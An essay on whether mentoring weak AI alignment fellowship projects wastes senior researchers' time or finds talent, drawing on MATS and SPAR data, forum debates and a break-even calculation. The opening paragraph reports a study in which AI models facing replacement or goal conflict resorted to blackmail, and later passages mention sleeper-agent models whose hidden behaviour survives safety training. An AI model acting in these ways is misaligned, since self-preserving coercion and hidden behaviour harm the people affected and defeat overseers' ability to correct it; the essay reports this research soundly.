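# Is mentoring weak alignment projects wasted time or a way to find talent?

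## What mentoring involves and who supplies the time

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend, and how to notice when they don't. It is part of the wider field of AI safety, which also includes security and government policy. Some of the work is mathematical, and much of it is experimental. In one project, newcomers at the AI company Anthropic put 16 leading models into simulated companies where they could send email and read sensitive files. When faced with replacement or a conflict of goals, models from several developers resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail.

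*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Żurek, 2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring, reports that most researchers now seem to enter the field through a fellowship. In a fellowship, an experienced researcher (the mentor) supervises a newcomer (the mentee) on a research project for a few months. A mentoring programme selects the newcomers, usually called fellows or scholars, pairs them with mentors and pays for the arrangement.

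Some mentored projects add little to the field, and some critics think most of them do. A project is weak if informed people expect its results to add little to alignment research, whatever the mentee learns from it. Researchers disagree about whether mentors should spend time on such projects. The loss to the mentor's own research depends on displacement, the share of mentoring hours that would otherwise have gone into it. Defenders of mentoring weigh two benefits against that loss. The training effect is the improvement in a mentee that the mentoring itself causes. The discovery effect is the value of learning who is good when that changes whom the field later hires, funds or supervises.

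### A typical arrangement

The best-documented programme is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security), a nonprofit that brings mentees to Berkeley or London for 10 to 12 weeks of full-time research. For the cohort starting in January 2027, MATS pays a stipend of $6,400 a month and covers housing, meals, travel and computing. The mentors volunteer their time, and most hold research jobs at companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI or at nonprofits such as Redwood Research.

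Each mentor or group of mentors leads a "stream" with its own research agenda, and streams differ a lot in who chooses the question. In MATS's *Autumn 2026* cohort, the mentors of a cybersecurity stream assign the direction and leave the tactics to the mentee. Anthropic's mentors first pitch projects, which mentees try out for about a week before stating their preferences, and whoever pitched a project supervises it. One biosecurity mentor gives the mentee wide latitude, provided the mentor agrees that the project is useful and viable. Mentees seem to invent few projects from scratch, so when a question turns out not to matter, the mentor has usually proposed it or at least approved it.

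The mentor's main contribution is a weekly meeting. MATS tells mentees in its *Frequently asked questions* to expect at least an hour a week, with messages in between. In practice the time varies more widely. Two of the autumn biosecurity streams advertise a single meeting of 30 to 60 minutes, while at the Alignment Research Center, a small theory group in Berkeley, two to three hours a week is not uncommon. Some mentors see their mentees as a group. In the control stream of MATS's *Summer 2026* cohort (AI control means keeping a system from doing harm even if it is misaligned), the mentee brings a log of the week's research and the mentor gives high-level guidance on it. Mentors also differ in how much hands-on help they give. One autumn mentor warns applicants not to expect any debugging, while a summer mentor says he enjoys being closely involved.

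Much of the remaining support comes from research managers, MATS employees who meet most mentees and mentors every week. They track progress and help with stalled projects and grant applications. They may also offer productivity coaching, career advice and help with conference submissions (MATS, 2026). A mentor without a research manager would have to do this work or leave it undone.

Mentees write a research plan partway through and present a poster at the end. They can then apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months, which MATS grants based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the mentee's work so far. About three quarters of mentees continue. MATS estimates that the extension makes up around 60% of mentees' total time in the programme, so mentoring usually lasts well beyond the first three months. MATS expects mentees to work with a lot of autonomy during the extension,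 so mentoring probably takes fewer hours per week.

SPAR, a part-time, remote programme, asks mentors to propose a project, choose mentees from the applicants to it (or choose nobody), and supervise them for 2 to 10 hours a week over three months. Mentees work 5 to 20 hours a week. In Anthropic's four-month fellowship, the company's researchers pitch ideas and the fellows choose among them.

### How many people, and how many hours

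A MATS mentee who meets a mentor for one hour a week over 12 weeks uses 12 hours of the mentor's time and puts in 480 of their own. Reading drafts and answering messages increase the mentor's time per mentee, and group meetings reduce it. A SPAR mentor commits to roughly 26 to 130 hours a round, possibly spread over several mentees.

Selection also takes time, some of it from mentors. MATS had 2,203 applicants for summer 2026, according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* Screening and scoring by language models left 804 for the streams to consider. The streams advanced 519 of them to a work test or interview and ranked 189. MATS made 126 offers, about one for every 17.5 applicants.

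That cohort was the largest MATS had run, with 120 mentees and 100 mentors. The summer 2025 cohort had 98 mentees and 57 mentors. MATS also moved to three cohorts a year during 2026. The ratio of mentors to mentees in summer 2026 is a poor measure of anyone's workload, since several mentors may share a project and a few mentors take on many people. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), has worked with about 60 MATS mentees over the years.

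SPAR listed more than 130 projects for spring 2026, about 50% more than in its previous round. Anthropic has taken more than 200 fellows since early 2025. Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people across the field to finish research fellowships in 2026. Not all of them work on alignment in the narrow sense. MATS, for example, also has tracks for policy, biosecurity and founding organisations.

If each of those graduates used 12 hours of a mentor's time, the total would be 24,000 to 30,000 hours, about what 13 to 17 full-time researchers work in a year (at 1,800 hours each). This rough estimate leaves out extensions, selection and work between meetings, so the true total could easily be two or three times as high. The bigger problem is that it treats every mentor's hour as equal.

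### Scarce supervisors, plentiful volunteers

Organisations that hire from these programmes report a shortage of people who can supervise. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. He concluded that a shortage of senior researchers is a major bottleneck for technical organisations, because each senior researcher can take on only a few juniors before the quality of supervision drops, even where there is money to hire more. Organisations respond by hiring people who need little supervision and relying on references from researchers they trust. Teichman presents this as a synthesis of impressions and gives no counts. Żurek reaches the same conclusion but relies partly on Teichman's interviews, so he does not independently confirm it.

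Yet MATS turns mentors away. For its winter 2024–25 cohort, 87 prospective mentors asked for a total of 223 mentees, but MATS had planned for about 80. It accepted 38 mentors and ended up with 77 mentees. For summer 2025, 115 people applied to mentor. In the discussion under his post *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd (2025), one of MATS's two executive directors, put the mentor acceptance rate for winter 2026 at 27%, down from 100% in summer 2022. He also reported that applications to mentor were growing 2.2-fold a year, faster than applications from would-be mentees.

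The two facts are consistent if many people are willing to mentor but few are strong mentors, and the details of MATS's selection mostly support this. Twelve outside advisors rated the mentors who applied from 1 to 10, each concentrating on the research areas they knew. MATS generally accepted anyone who averaged 7 or more, then added some applicants between 5 and 7 to keep a range of research approaches. Some of the accepted mentors took fewer mentees than MATS offered them. MATS gave the spare places to other mentors and to people on its waiting list, but still fell three short of its target. Advisors were also hard to get, as only 12 of the about 30 people MATS invited were available.

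Many willing mentors are also not senior. SPAR looks for mentors with the research experience of a late PhD student or a MATS scholar, so someone can be a mentee one year and a mentor the next. This adds capacity, but these mentors are unlikely to be the supervisors that Teichman's interviewees say they lack. Applicants seem to notice the difference. SPAR's most popular project of autumn 2025 received 249 applications and its least popular received five, according to its *Advice for applying*, where SPAR also notes that well-known mentors and organisations tend to attract more applicants.

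Some of the rejected mentors may be good, though. MATS set its cut-offs partly to fit the number of mentees it wanted, so a mentor can miss out because the programme has run out of places. The ratings are also the opinions of a dozen insiders, several of whom mentor at MATS themselves. Mentoring takes an hour a week for three months, with a research manager handling much of the rest, so plenty of researchers could be willing to mentor but not have time to manage an employee all year.

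Żurek finds that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, yet many also take fewer people than they have room for. This is consistent with mentors who would rather leave places empty than spend time on applicants they have doubts about.

How much research mentoring displaces depends on who the mentor is. An hour from a busy researcher whom advisors rate highly plausibly displaces work that the field would miss. An hour from someone who finished a fellowship last year displaces much less senior research, but may also be less useful to the mentee. Some mentors volunteer partly because they expect the mentee's work to advance their own agenda, which makes the net loss harder to estimate.

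### Three things "weak" can mean

People who call a project weak may have quite different faults in mind, and the faults come to light at different times.

Sometimes people who call a project weak mean that its question is unimportant, so even a perfect answer would change nothing. One critic, replying to Kidd's post, accused MATS of filling up with mentors who work on "useless but easy problems", but soon added that the comment was low-effort and gave no argument. Kidd disagreed, and said that MATS defers a good deal to its committee of experts. In principle, anyone can assess this kind of weakness before the work starts, because the question and the reasons for asking it are written down within the first weeks. SPAR requires every proposal to have a clear "theory of change", an account of how the project would help reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI. But Kidd and the critic were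 both informed, and they still disagreed about which problems matter when judging the same set of mentors. How often such early judgements turn out right is a separate, empirical question.

Poor execution is a different complaint, where the question is good but the mentee runs the experiment without a sensible baseline, reads a pattern into noise, or loses half the term to a bug. An applicant's record gives little more than a hint of this risk. The faults appear during the work, in the weekly log and the research plan, and sometimes only when someone asks an awkward question at the poster. They are also the faults a mentor has the best chance of fixing during the project, so they are an odd reason to refuse to mentor.

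Some sound projects produce negative results. Suppose a mentee carefully tests whether a method for detecting deception in one model works on others, and learns that it does not. The test was still worth running, because nobody could have known the result beforehand. Garg, in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), describes fellowship projects as "more like a bet than a menu". A clear negative result can also save other people the attempt if the mentee writes it up, but the incentives may not favour doing so. A MATS mentor complained in the same discussion under Kidd's post that mentees' careers benefit most from legible projects, even where the mentor would rather they spent the time thinking.

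Because the definition of a weak project depends on what people expect, it includes projects that ask an unimportant question and projects whose poor execution there was good reason to foresee, but not careful attempts that happened to find little. But at the end of the term, a poster with a small result can look much the same in all three cases, so anyone who judges a programme by its finished projects will count the unlucky ones along with the badly chosen ones.

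## The arguments made by researchers on each side

Most of the argument over mentoring has taken place in forum comments, among people who mentor, run programmes or hire from them. They rely largely on personal impressions, and few give numbers. Even so, evidence could support or undermine the premises on both sides.

### The case against spending the hours

Nearly everyone in the debate accepts that good mentors are scarce. According to Kidd, who became MATS's chief executive in 2026, training a researcher is slow and many people drop out. It often requires an apprenticeship with one of a small group of mentors, partly because much of what the mentors know is hard to put into words. A commenter under *AI safety undervalues founders* added that when programmes receive a very large number of applications, they have to filter more aggressively and so overlook more good candidates.

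Mentoring could still be a good use of scarce hours if mentees contributed enough, so critics also need a reason to expect little from them. John Wentworth, an alignment theorist who trained about a dozen MATS mentees in the summer of 2022, argued that newcomers tend to start with the same few bad ideas. He was answering people who wanted to fund almost everyone who asked, as venture capitalists back many start-ups in the hope that a few succeed. That strategy depends on the bets being fairly independent. Suppose 20 newcomers each have a 5% chance of a useful result. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). If all 20 pursue the same idea, and it works for either all of them or none, the chance is still 5%.

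Wentworth estimates that about three quarters of newcomers from machine learning first suggest some version of training one AI to help align another, for instance by interpreting its internals or finding flaws in its plans. People less familiar with the standard arguments suggest training on human feedback, or fixing problems as they turn up. Those who prefer theory tend to reinvent inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what people want from their behavior. Wentworth's own first idea was of this kind. He thinks most newcomers take about five years to get from their first idea to something plausibly useful, though he admits he has very little data.

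This doesn't clearly count against mentoring. Wentworth guessed that his summer of training had saved the median mentee about three of those five years. He had mentees look for holes in their own plans, argue in teams and switch projects often. In *How (not) to choose a research project*, Garrett, Chu and Johannes describe what this was like for three of them. They set out to find a general method for turning intuitive concepts, such as roundness, into precise mathematical definitions. Within their first three weeks, after some reading and a talk with another researcher, they decided the project was bad and started again. But when a reader asked Wentworth whether he should now train people instead of doing research, he still valued his own technical work more and hoped to hand most of the training to others.

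His complaint also applies mainly to projects that newcomers choose, whereas mentors propose or approve most projects in the big programmes. But mentors can also favour the same approach. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report that 20 mentors supervised 63 mentees in MATS's fifth cohort, in the winter of 2023–24, and one commenter recalls that a third to a half of that cohort's projects were in mechanistic interpretability. If that approach had failed, a large share of the projects would have failed too. The same commenter had a higher opinion of MATS after its projects became less concentrated in that field.

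Others put the odds for beginners even lower than Wentworth does. A researcher finishing a doctorate in AI governance warned newcomers that 80 to 100% of their early project ideas would be bad. In the replies, someone familiar with Berkeley's highly selective AI programme guessed that more than 95% of its incoming doctoral students have bad ideas, often because they don't know the existing work or have misunderstood the field's goals. A mentor can correct these mistakes fairly quickly, so the high failure rate is mostly a reason for mentors to choose the question. But the governance researcher said that senior people are reluctant to give their best ideas to somebody who might carry them out badly, so they may hand over their second-best ones.

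In another reply, a commenter agreed that the advice would help many people but asked for caveats. The commenter argued that some beginners have excellent ideas, and that in a field without settled methods, a few years of supervision may replace a beginner's good judgement with an expert's worse judgement. The example was quantum information theory, which physicists might have developed much sooner if supervisors hadn't spent decades steering students away from the foundations of quantum mechanics. That can't be tested, but if the commenter is right, mentoring sometimes deprives a field of ideas as well as taking up time.

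A few critics worry that mentoring could do more harm than good. One commenter under *AI safety undervalues founders* helped the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment group, recruit at workshops from 2018 to 2020. The commenter's clearest effect on anyone was that a participant quit an unrelated job a few months later to work on making OpenAI's models more capable. Kidd replied that only about 2% of MATS alumni do capabilities work at frontier companies. Another 22% work on safety at for-profit companies, and whether they count as successes depends on what one thinks of those companies.

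### The replies from people who mentor

Defenders of mentoring can accept that most projects produce little, because they expect most of the value to come from a few people. One organiser of short courses for newcomers explained that a course of 15 is mainly for the best three, who often achieve more than the other 12 combined. The course takes 15 because nobody knows beforehand exactly who the three will be. On this view, mentoring a dozen weak projects is worthwhile if it finds three strong researchers. The argument holds only if working with people reveals something that a quicker test would miss, and if somebody then acts on what the mentor has learned.

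Kidd's favourite example is Neel Nanda, though Nanda is a mentor rather than a mentee. In the same discussion, Kidd reminded Nanda that he had relatively few papers and little mentoring experience when MATS first approached him. Kidd now counts him among the field's most influential mentors and researchers and says he would make the same bet again, but doesn't say how many similar bets went badly.

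Mentors may also benefit directly, by having to explain and defend their views. The 2024 interview *How I select alignment research projects* gives a small example. Ethan Perez, who works at Anthropic and supervises many newcomers, recommended trying experiments before thinking hard about why they matter. Henry Sleight, one of the interviewers and a mentee of Perez, asked whether this worked for Perez only because his intuitions about alignment were already good. Perez called that fair, but denied that his intuitions were especially strong. He later warned that junior researchers would probably do worse with a purely experimental approach unless a mentor gave them a direction. Sleight's question may have helped draw out this limit on Perez's advice, but one conversation can't show that anybody's research improved.

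The extra labour a mentee provides could matter more than the conversation. In a related thread, one commenter claimed that most senior researchers have more good ideas than they can carry out, so a capable mentee would be valuable even without any ideas of their own. Another doubted this because the field still seemed to lack ideas likely to solve alignment.

Defenders also say that nobody can reliably pick the important projects in advance. *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns*, an earlier reply to fears about growth, concedes that defining good alignment research is "very complicated". A comment under Wentworth's 2024 essay *The Field of AI Alignment* argues that funders will struggle to decide whom to support if outsiders can't understand good work for years.

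Wentworth accepts the uncertainty but rejects the conclusion. When a reader complained that researchers reject ideas merely because they aren't guaranteed to work, he answered that nobody in such a young field will prove that an approach fails, that decisions don't require proof, and that people already have a great deal of evidence from similar problems. If an approach looks unlikely to work, he thinks one or two people might pursue it for variety and everyone else should move on. The disagreement therefore depends on how much better than chance these early judgements are. Even if they were no better than chance, that alone wouldn't favour mentoring, because the project a mentor gave up to make time would be just as hard to judge.

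### Are mentees getting worse?

The fullest argument about quality took place in late 2025 under *AI safety undervalues founders*. Kidd wanted the field to grow much faster and said he didn't really understand the fear that growth would lower its quality. He argued that if outreach brought in weaker people, grantmakers and selective programmes could keep their standards high. He expected the total impact to rise even if the average researcher got worse.

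Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, replied that standards are not so easy to maintain. He argued that people who feel unfairly excluded have a reason to game the tests, which makes nearly every way of judging talent less reliable. In the worst case, groups of them try to weaken the field's judgement to get in. He compared this to the pressure on elite universities to lower admission standards and inflate grades.

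Kidd answered that the bar at MATS had risen with every cohort for four years, and that he felt little pressure from rejected applicants, though that might change with time. Habryka was astonished, because it was "very very obvious" to him that the median participant had been getting worse for several cohorts. He claimed that by the end of the programme, half the participants couldn't really explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival or long-term future. They might be better at machine learning than the early mentees, but he was sure they would contribute less to the field.

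Kidd thought the claim about half the participants was wrong. He said MATS had accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025 (about 7% of those who completed every stage). He also reported steady rises in mentor evaluations, job placements and scores on CodeSignal, a standardised coding test, but he had no charts ready to share.

The acceptance rate is weak evidence. Habryka pointed out that it would be expected to fall if more people were trying to game the selection. It also depends heavily on who applies. A programme with 90 places and 270 applicants accepts a third of them. If another 1,800 people with no chance of admission apply, the rate drops to 4.3%, but the same 90 people get in. Coding scores are harder to dismiss, but they measure a skill that Habryka said he didn't much care about at the margin.

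He found the mentor evaluations more interesting, and asked whether Kidd could break them down by mentor. He guessed that the average score had risen because MATS had taken on more mentors who mainly wanted machine learning skill, and had become good at finding it for them. Kidd said this was basically correct. A growing number of mentors cared about carrying out research well and less about knowledge of AI safety strategy, which Kidd considered a good thing. So the higher scores may partly reflect a change in what mentors wanted.

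The scores had also started high. In *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem*, mentors rated their enthusiasm for a mentee to continue at 7 out of 10 or higher for 94% of mentees. When nearly everyone scores well, large differences can go unnoticed. Ratings of several cohorts by the same mentors would be much more informative, but nobody in the thread produced any.

Kidd thought Habryka had noticed a shift from theoretical to empirical research, with mentees spending more time on experiments and less on reading about strategy than three years earlier. MATS had tried strategy workshops and reading groups, but few people engaged with them. Kidd added that most of the technical mentors Habryka admired seemed to think research taste, the ability to pick questions worth the effort, could be learned on the job. Habryka agreed that it often could, but he worried about recruiting people who didn't seem to care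 deeply about existential risk. He also doubted that most mentors, even those doing good research, knew what mattered most for the field.

By this stage both sides agreed that recent mentees were probably better at experiments than earlier ones, and that a smaller share of them were interested in strategy. They disagreed about which of the two the field needs, and coding scores can't show that. Kidd expected mentors to start valuing strategy more again as AI took over some of the experimental work.

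A participant in both the fourth and eighth cohorts gave a more mixed account in the same discussion. They guessed that quality had slipped a little. They had met fewer very impressive people in the eighth cohort, but also remembered more "very incompetent" people in the fourth. Some members of the eighth cohort had apparently never thought much about existential risk, though most were very concerned about it.

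A commenter elsewhere suggested an explanation that fits these memories, but called it mostly armchair reasoning. Early cohorts attracted people already absorbed in an obscure subject, so they varied widely. Later cohorts, chosen more for coding skill, might be better on average but contain fewer exceptional people. If this is right, average scores are a poor guide to the discovery effect, which depends on those exceptional people.

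Mentors' incentives could make this worse. One defender of letting mentors choose their mentees came to accept that mentors are likely to pick whoever will finish the current project. That person won't always have the most promising career ahead.

### Careers reward visible results

The MATS mentor who worried about legible projects (ones whose results outsiders can easily recognise) thought most of the projects at a recent poster session looked "shallow". He admitted that he had only skimmed them and that deep work is hard to finish in three months. His model was his own 2017 internship with the alignment researcher Owain Evans, when he mostly sat and thought about AI safety. He came away with a few blog posts and, he believes, a habit of thinking more deeply. He wrote in a comment under *AI safety undervalues founders* that he had picked people for his latest cohort who seemed happy to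 work this way, and that he didn't yet know how it would turn out.

Mentees have good reason to want work they can show. *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem* reports that three quarters of mentees still saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in alignment when the programme ended. According to *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, many mentees said that they often produce legible work only during the extension. A mentee who spends three months thinking therefore runs a real risk, though Kidd suggested that the pressure to produce such work might not be very great, since most mentees get an extension.

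If the incentive is strong, some projects will be deliberately weak, because a safe, modest result helps the mentee more than an ambitious failure. Programmes and employers would then have a reason to change what they reward, and finished projects would be a poor measure of what mentees learned.

### What a defender of mentoring concedes

In 2026 a commenter suggested that MATS fill one cohort partly by lottery, to compare similar applicants who did and didn't get in. Kidd asked what the main benefits would be, given that the results would take 6 to 18 months. He feared that choosing even slightly worse mentees, especially for the best mentors, could do great harm in the long run, mainly by wasting those mentors' time. He described mentors, not mentees, as MATS's main client, and said that the best mentors want to work only with the strongest applicants.

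One of mentoring's most committed defenders accepts a central part of the loss view, that a strong mentor's time is precious and is wasted on the wrong person. Unlike the critics, he believes MATS mostly finds the right people.

Kidd's objection is also hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can tell in advance who or what will matter. If the ranking of applicants near the cut-off were mostly chance, mentors would lose almost nothing if a lottery chose among them. His fear makes sense only if selectors can distinguish good applicants from slightly worse ones. He could consistently hold that people are easier to judge than projects, but that claim needs its own evidence.

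### Whose projects are weak?

Senior researchers' projects attract the same criticism as newcomers'. Perez says he sometimes chooses a project by starting from a problem and looking for an approach. At other times he starts from a technique or a surprising result that seems promising, and works out what it is good for as he goes.

When he works the second way, he may spend a day on quick experiments, write up the results and the motivation, and send the document to colleagues. Their reactions help him decide whether to continue. If the direction turns out not to matter, he has lost a day, or sometimes a couple of hours. He is wary of any project where a single experiment takes more than a day, or where the first one needs a month of preparation. For a more developed proposal, he finds the most relevant criticism is often that even complete success wouldn't be very important.

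Perez thinks alignment researchers underrate this approach. He has seen many junior researchers spend a month reading, find a strong critique of every research direction and lose heart, when they could have run a small experiment in an hour.

A commenter on the interview wrote that people shouldn't imitate how Perez chooses projects. The commenter argued that starting from whatever is quick and whatever others are discussing leads to "very mediocre projects" that get published and talked about, but that someone else would probably have done something similar anyway.

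Perez replied that people who don't like his research shouldn't follow his advice on choosing projects. He believes some existing research agendas are fairly promising and badly understaffed, so a fast team could double the good work done on one of them. He thinks anyone who finds the existing agendas unpromising, or believes they already get more attention than they deserve, should work differently. He also defended his record of starting from problems. His work on "sleeper agents", models with hidden behaviour that safety training fails to remove, came partly from a week a colleague spent thinking about which failures were worth demonstrating.

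Publications and citations can't settle this disagreement, because the critic expects Perez's method to produce plenty of both. It would be more useful to know what other people would have done without him. Quick work on popular topics adds little if alignment mainly lacks good ideas, but it could be very valuable if the field mainly lacks people to carry out the ideas it has.

Kidd and Wentworth would also disagree about whether a mentee's project on scalable oversight is promising. Scalable oversight often means using AI to help people supervise other AI systems. Kidd includes it in a list of promising agendas in *AI safety undervalues founders*, but it is close to the idea Wentworth hears from most newcomers and considers bad.

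After MATS dropped two mentors, a critic accused it of favouring "useless but easy problems". Kidd said that both mentors did important research, and that the decision had been hard and was made with advice from experts and feedback from past mentees. The critic then called MATS the most impressively well-run organisation they had come across, and explained that most of their objections were to what the majority of alignment researchers believe. But they didn't accept deference to a committee as an excuse, and wanted MATS to defend its choice of research directly, which they agreed Kidd was willing to do.

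### What evidence would count

Anyone testing these claims has to specify the judges and measures beforehand, or each side can redefine quality to suit itself. The table gives a falsifiable version of each claim.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Mentoring uses up research time that the field needs | Strong researchers produce clearly more good work in terms when they don't mentor | Their output stays the same, or the hours come out of less useful work |
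| Newcomers repeat the same few bad ideas | First proposals fall into a few groups, and the same people's later proposals score much higher with judges who don't know which came first | First proposals vary widely, or score about as well as later ones |
| The quality of mentees has fallen | Mentors who supervised several cohorts rate later mentees lower on a fixed scale, or later cohorts contain fewer outstanding researchers at the same career stage | The same mentors' ratings hold steady or rise, and the number of outstanding researchers keeps pace |
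| Competition for places leads applicants to game selection | Application scores rise but predict later performance less and less well | Application scores predict performance as well as they used to |
| Mentoring finds strong researchers | Mentor evaluations predict later work better than application scores do, and change whom organisations hire | Application scores do just as well, or employers ignore what mentors have learned |
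| Mentoring makes people better researchers | Applicants just above the cut-off later do better work than those just below it | The two groups do about equally well |
| Mentoring improves the mentor's own research | Mentors change their plans because of mentees, or finish valuable work they would otherwise have dropped | Mentors report enjoyment but can point to no change in their research |
| Nobody can tell which projects will matter | Experts' early ratings bear little relation to how the same projects look years later | Early ratings pick out the important projects much better than chance |
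| Careers push mentees towards legible projects | Mentees with secure funding choose slower and riskier questions than those looking for jobs | Both groups choose similar questions |

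## When the hours pay for themselves: a calculation

A short formula shows how often mentoring has to give the field a strong researcher it would otherwise have lacked before it repays the mentor's hours. With everything counted in hours of senior research:

net value = project value + (p × V) + gain to the mentor − (h × d)

Here p is the chance that the mentoring produces an extra strong researcher, V is what that researcher is worth, h is the hours the mentor spends, and d is displacement.

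In a case unfavorable to mentoring, the project is worthless, the mentor gains nothing, and every hour comes out of research, so d = 1. Suppose an extra strong researcher is worth 1,000 senior hours (all figures in this example are illustrative). Then 12 hours of mentoring, one a week for a MATS term, break even when p is 12/1,000, or 1.2%. A mentor who spends 10 hours on selection, two hours a week with the mentee during the term, and one hour a week during a six-month extension uses 60 hours and breaks even when p is 6%.

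Counts of successful alumni overstate p, because some of those people would have succeeded anyway. If only one success in four depended on the mentoring, the observed success rate must be four times the required p, or 4.8% for 12 hours of mentoring and 24% for 60. Comparing participants with applicants who narrowly missed selection, and following up with alumni, can help to estimate the true share.

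These thresholds are close enough to insiders' guesses that the calculation doesn't settle the question. In the discussion under the review of its summer 2023 cohort, someone at MATS found it plausible that the top one to five mentees account for most of the impact. In a cohort of 63, the size of the next one, that would be 1.6% to 7.9%. If those few are the only strong researchers, and one in four owes it to the programme, spending 12 hours per mentee is worthwhile at the top of that range but not at the bottom, and spending 60 hours isn't worthwhile anywhere in it.

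### What a strong researcher is worth

The 1,000 hours could easily be wrong by a factor of five in either direction. One way to build a better estimate is to use the models described in *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, which were made for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. The models measure research in years of work, each 2,000 hours, by an average machine-learning research scientist. A PhD student counts as a tenth of a scientist. Research done a year from now counts for 20% less than research done today, mainly because early work in a young field faces less competition and influences later research more.

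With that discount, ten years of full-time research starting today are worth about 4.5 years of present work. If the newcomer first needs three years to reach the mentor's level, the ten years that follow are worth about 2.3 years, or 4,600 hours. Ten years of work from someone who starts today but only ever contributes a tenth as much as the mentor are worth about 900 hours. So 1,000 hours is a low estimate for a mentee who eventually matches the mentor, but too high for a useful assistant who leaves after a few years.

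The result depends heavily on the discount rate. The Center's modellers thought 30% a year was plausible too, and noted that the rate should be higher if advanced AI arrives sooner. At 50%, the career is worth 500 hours if it begins in three years and 2,000 if it begins in one. Anyone who expects AI to take over most alignment research within a few years should therefore be much less willing to spend senior researchers' time on newcomers, except those who will be useful almost at once.

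The Center's estimates of value fell about 20-fold for a student group and about 50-fold for undergraduate research stipends once it allowed for discounting, dropout and changes in productivity over a career. The stipends still came out ahead of paying an exceptional scientist directly, at 340 research years per million dollars against 170. A summer course for undergraduates came to only 19. The modellers describe their inputs as first-pass guesses, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the wide gap between student programmes is a good reason to judge each kind of mentoring separately.

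V also depends on who the mentor is, because it is measured in that mentor's hours. In the same models, an exceptional scientist counts as ten average ones. If such a person trains someone who turns out average, V is a tenth of what it would be for an average mentor. Mentoring is therefore hardest to justify for the best researchers, unless they are also much better at finding or training people.

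### Which inputs decide the answer

The table changes one input at a time. In the starting case, there is full displacement, a strong researcher is worth 1,000 hours, there are no other gains, and one in four successes depends on the mentoring.

| Change to the starting case | Success rate needed for 12 hours | Success rate needed for 60 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 24% |
| Every success depends on the mentoring | 1.2% | 6% |
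| One success in ten does | 12% | 60% |
| A strong researcher is worth 4,600 hours | 1.0% | 5.2% |
| A strong researcher is worth 500 hours | 9.6% | 48% |
| Only a quarter of the hours displace research | 1.2% | 6% |
| The project or the mentor's own gain is worth 10 hours | 0.8% | 20% |

The value of a strong researcher and the share of successes that depend on mentoring matter most, because either could plausibly vary tenfold. The mentor controls the number of hours, and keeping it low can make mentoring worthwhile even if the other estimates are quite pessimistic. A modest gain from the project changes the answer only when the hours are few. For example, saving ten hours would nearly offset the time spent on a light arrangement, but only a small part of the time spent on a heavy one.

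Mentoring can also do harm. By Kidd's count, 2% of MATS alumni do capabilities work at frontier companies. If each of them does as much harm as a strong researcher does good, and a quarter of them would have done something harmless without the programme, the expected harm is 5 hours per mentee (2% × ¼ × 1,000). This raises the success rate needed to justify 12 hours of mentoring from 4.8% to 6.8%.

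A programme deciding whether to grow should also apply the formula to the last mentee it would admit, not the average one. In a cohort with a 5% success rate, all the successes might come from the top half of the ranking. If selection works as well as Kidd believes, people near the cut-off are much less likely to succeed than the cohort's overall rate implies, and a mentor who drops them loses little.

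### Hours that were never going to be research

Assuming that every hour of mentoring displaces an hour of research is probably too harsh for most mentors. Many researchers find they can do only two to five hours of concentrated work a day, with lighter work around it. Professors have long combined research and teaching on roughly this basis. If a mentor has finished four hours of hard thinking by mid-afternoon, a call with a mentee may displace almost no research. At 25% displacement, 12 hours of mentoring displace three hours of research.

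This works only if mentoring is light work, and the useful part may not be. Nanda, in a call for MATS applicants, described his main role as lending mentees his research taste while they develop their own. That includes choosing problems, spotting other explanations for a result and knowing when to abandon a dead end. He thinks such skills take a long time to gain but very little time to use, which supports short meetings. But spotting the flaw in an experiment takes concentration, even in a ten-minute meeting. A tired mentor may miss it, and the mentee then spends another week on a bad experiment.

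Displacement also depends on timing. A half-hour call at eleven can ruin a morning that would have gone into a proof, in which case displacement exceeds 100% because more research time is lost than the call takes.

The argument also fails when the mentor's lighter hours are already full. Most senior researchers have colleagues' drafts to read and people to hire, and many have a team to manage. If mentoring pushes those tasks into the morning, it still displaces research. If an employee gets less supervision instead, displacement is zero by definition, but the field still loses something. Suppose 3 of the 12 hours come out of research and 9 out of supervising employees, and an hour of that supervision is worth half an hour of research. The field then loses the equivalent of 7.5 hours of research, not 3. This calculation is probably more realistic for team leads who already complain that they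 can't supervise enough people.

Mentoring can take less of a senior researcher's time. Nanda sees mentees in pairs for an hour and a half a week, or nine hours per person over 12 weeks. Research managers help a little: mentors in the winter 2023–24 cohort told MATS that research management had gained them a median of four productive hours, about a ninth of the time needed to see three mentees for an hour a week each over 12 weeks. A mentor can also pass a newcomer to someone less senior. Nanda told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that people who joined his team within the last six months can often mentor well and are more likely to have time. If their hours are worth a third of his, 12 hours of their mentoring are equivalent to four of his. Handing the mentee over would still be a bad exchange if it cut the mentee's chances by more than two thirds.

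### Training people and finding them

The term p × V combines the training effect and the discovery effect, which depend on different things.

Training can be worth the mentor's time even if everyone trained would have made it eventually. With a 20% discount, starting someone's ten-year career a year earlier is worth about 900 senior hours if that person will match the mentor. A follow-up study that measured only whether mentees and rejected applicants both ended up in the field would miss this benefit. Small improvements also add up. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he can have much more impact by making 10 to 20 other researchers better. If 15 researchers were already as productive as he is and he made each of them 10% more productive, the field would gain one and a half researchers' work for as long as the improvement lasted.

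Discovering talent is valuable only if it changes what somebody does next. Suppose an organisation has one vacancy and a known candidate worth 400 senior hours. A newcomer has a 10% chance of being worth 1,000 hours and a 90% chance of being worth 100, for an expected value of 190. Without more information, the organisation hires the known candidate. If mentoring reveals exactly how good the newcomer is, without making them any better, there is a 10% chance that the organisation switches and gains 600 hours. The information is therefore worth 60 hours on average, so mentoring is worthwhile if it takes 12 hours but only breaks even at 60.

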